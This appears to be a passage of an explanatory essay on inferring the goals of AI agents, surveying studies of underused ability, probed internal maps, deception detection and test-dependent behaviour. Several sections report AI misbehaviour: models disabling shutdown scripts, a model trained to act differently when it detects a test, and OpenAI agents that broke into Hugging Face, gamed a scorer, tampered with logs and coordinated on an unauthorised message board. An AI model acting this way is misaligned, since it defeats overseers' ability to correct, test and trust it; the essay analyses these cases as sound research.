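In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model estimates heights well enough, when that is its only task, to build towers averaging 17 cm, but actually builds towers averaging 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random choice, out of the 2 cm its skill allows, so its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. With five blocks, a perfect builder would average 17.5 cm, and comparing the model with that builder would lower its score to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 because of its limited skill.

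In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all long since superseded. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. They took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did very well at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build.

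Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. This supports the claim that the scores reflect something like effort. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

A model might score low for reasons other than unwillingness. It might fail to combine skills that it has separately, though Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always had the right idea of how to proceed. They also found that the longer texts in the larger tasks didn't explain the results. The models might instead have been pursuing a second goal, such as finishing quickly, which their developers may have trained into them. Similarly, a mouse that stops looking for cheese to save energy is still pursuing its goals. The score measures how much a model does for the goal in its instructions, so a model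 that strongly pursues a different goal can still score low.

The method also leaves out runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. These runs were rare for the better models, but excluding them may make the weaker models' scores too high. The excluded runs can include giving up and going round in circles, which are among the behaviours an observer would most want to know about.

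### Comparing behaviour with an internal map

A model can also make a bad move because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B behaves and also tried to read its beliefs from its activations. The model received the whole grid as text, including the walls and a goal square, and moved one square at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from completely open to mazes.

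The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that, unlike the agent that always ran right, the model didn't need the goal to be in a familiar position to succeed.

Arghal and colleagues tested a model in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.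 An observer who had seen only the grid with the door would have concluded that the model fetched the key only to open the door.

To read the model's beliefs, researchers trained separate small networks, called *probes*, to work out from its activations what was in each square. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, even in the largest grids, but was much less reliable about walls. The model seems to have had a rough map that preserved what mattered most for the task.

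Arghal and colleagues then asked which moves would be optimal if this map were correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid made sense on the map, ranging from 88.4% in grids with few obstacles to 37.4% in the most cluttered ones. Judged by behaviour alone, these moves looked like failures to pursue the goal, but with the map they look more like attempts to reach it based on wrong beliefs about the grid.

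The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many random mistakes would also fit the map. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a move that is wrong for the real goal may be right for one a square or two away. When Arghal and colleagues also considered up to ten possible locations for the agent and the goal, they could explain more of the moves. Some of that improvement was inevitable, since allowing more locations makes more moves count as correct.

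The two kinds of evidence also diverged after the model had reasoned about its move. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, against 25% for guessing. The model may have been replacing information about the grid with a decision. Somebody who examined it only at this stage might wrongly conclude that it had little information about where the goal was.

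Editing the activations was less successful than in the maze-solving network. It changed the model's moves only when Arghal and colleagues edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing single layers at the points where they had decoded the map had no effect. So the activations contain a map that can be decoded, but they haven't shown that the model uses it in that form. The probes also had no category for keys, so they don't help explain why the model went after useless keys.

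### Refusing to shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script so they could carry on. They occasionally did this even when they were told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to preserve themselves.

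Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been asked both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without being told which was more important. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

Their result counts strongly against the idea that these models had a powerful drive to keep running, since a sentence about priorities doesn't make shutting down any less final. But a model could still have a slight preference for staying on, which clear instructions outweigh.

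Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. Ambiguous instructions therefore can't easily explain every case. But a model may disobey to finish its task, without caring about its own survival. An observer could test this by announcing the shutdown after the last problem. A model that wanted to keep running would still have a reason to resist, but one that only wanted to finish the problems should not.

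### Why a language model can be harder to read than a dog

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that attributing goals to language models can be much harder than attributing them to animals. They accept Dennett's approach, but it gives less guidance when nobody knows what a system is likely to want. We can usually make a reasonable guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain.

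A language model's beliefs also change more easily with the context. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the instruction may have changed what it believed about itself. But when they gave it an elaborate role in an invented scenario, it almost always dropped the role once they told it to stop role-playing. The same kind of instruction can therefore change a model's beliefs or just give it a role. This undermines tests that try to change a model's beliefs and watch how it acts, because the observer may not know which happened.

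Another problem is that chatbots mostly talk. We usually discover that a person is lying when their actions conflict with what they say. If a model that only converses makes two conflicting statements, it is unclear which one expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions, such as writing and running software, though they warn that real tasks also allow more explanations of a model's behaviour.

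A dog's behaviour can illustrate what it takes to attribute a goal such as deceiving somebody. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. If it whines in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

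Smith and colleagues give an example in which a language model's wrong answers resemble deception. The model has to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon. Google's model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, then frequently added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to fool the user would probably have hidden this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely trying to refuse while also obeying the instruction to give a letter, though they acknowledge that it may have wanted to deceive and been bad at it.

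Language models are easier to study than animals in one respect, because an observer can repeat a test a thousand times with only one word changed, which is impossible with a dog. But even with a thousand results, the observer may still not know how the model interpreted its situation.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A mouse that avoids cheese whenever the laboratory lights are on would seem not to want cheese if experimenters tested it only with the lights on. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies artificial agents that can behave differently when something indicates a test. He proves that no result of a test can distinguish two agents that behave identically in every situation the test covers, even if they behave differently elsewhere.

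Stated like this, the theorem is nearly a tautology, since it assumes that the two agents behave identically in the test. A more useful result concerns how much they can differ outside it. An agent can treat tests and ordinary use differently only to the extent that it can tell them apart:

$$\text{JSD}(\text{acts in tests}, \text{acts in ordinary use}) \le I(\text{signal}; \text{setting})$$

The left side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's actions in tests and in ordinary use, and the right side is how much information its observations give about which setting it is in. If tests looked exactly like ordinary use, both sides would be zero.

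Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge always has guardrails in tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the second looked just as safe. In ordinary use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, the guardrails carry only about 0.31 bits of information about whether the agent is being tested, so even a fairly unreliable clue can hide a large difference between agents.

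He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when an opening instruction indicated a test and "comply" when it indicated ordinary use. It did this perfectly on new prompts, as long as the opening instruction had the same wording as in training. Santos-Grueiro then rephrased the opening instructions in 2,880 cases:

| What the rephrased instruction indicated | Answered "refuse" | Answered "comply" | Gave neither answer |
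|---|---|---|---|
| A test | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Ordinary use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model had learned to respond to particular wording. Without that wording, it usually gave neither answer, and when it did give one, it almost always refused. An observer could have exposed this model by rephrasing the instructions. Rephrasing would be less likely to work on a model that recognises tests by more general signs, such as how artificial the situation seems. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write certain prompts from an honesty test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

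Santos-Grueiro's experiment shows that ordinary training can make a model's behaviour depend on a signal that it is being tested. He trained the model to do this, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident. Nor does it show that such a model has a hidden goal, because a model that has learned to say "refuse" after a certain phrase may have no more of a goal than a dog that sits when it hears a whistle.

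### Judging the motive of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did so. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

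The order of events supports this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Agents that just wanted the answers would have had much less reason to continue once they had a general way to cheat. But agents that wanted the cheat to count still had a reason to learn about the scorer, because it might reject the cheat.

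The agents also left an unusual amount of written evidence. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The messages were addressed to other agents, so they were probably not meant to reassure the people running the test. The agents also wrote them during several days of work, which makes them better evidence of a motive than a single remark. However, Smith and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acts.

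Learning how a scorer works is more likely to be a means than an end, and METR's conclusion is compatible with several ends. The agents may have wanted a high score, or to complete a task that they understood as satisfying the scorer. They may also have become absorbed in the puzzle. An investigator could try to distinguish these motives by giving copies of the agents a full description of the scorer in a simulation. If the copies only used it to get a high score, the agents had probably studied the scorer for that purpose. If the copies kept investigating, they may have valued finding out for its own sake or distrusted the description. Giving other copies the answers would test the explanation that METR rejected.

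The agents may not have shared a motive either. According to METR, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and some may have joined because others asked them to. At least one refused. A reader comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes its reasoning, in which it guessed that another agent might be after hidden records of earlier runs and called this malicious. So the agents could recognise the attack as wrong, and at least one acted on that. This makes the attack harder to explain by the agents' lack of understanding, although the others may not have considered whether it was wrong.

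Wanting to harm Hugging Face is a less plausible motive, because it wouldn't explain why the agents worked so much on the scorer. Training may instead have rewarded the agents for getting past scorers so often that they did it from habit, without regard to the consequences, as a rat may keep pressing a lever. The agents planned and changed tactics over several days, which doesn't look like a habit in the usual sense. But training could still have given them a goal of satisfying scorers, as it gave the CoinRun agent a goal of moving right.

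The investigators had to work with what OpenAI let them see. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, but a reader criticised the company for imposing such restrictive terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller investigation should try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the agents would have done something even more serious in different circumstances. The logs alone aren't enough to answer the second question, because they record only what the agents did in the circumstances they faced.
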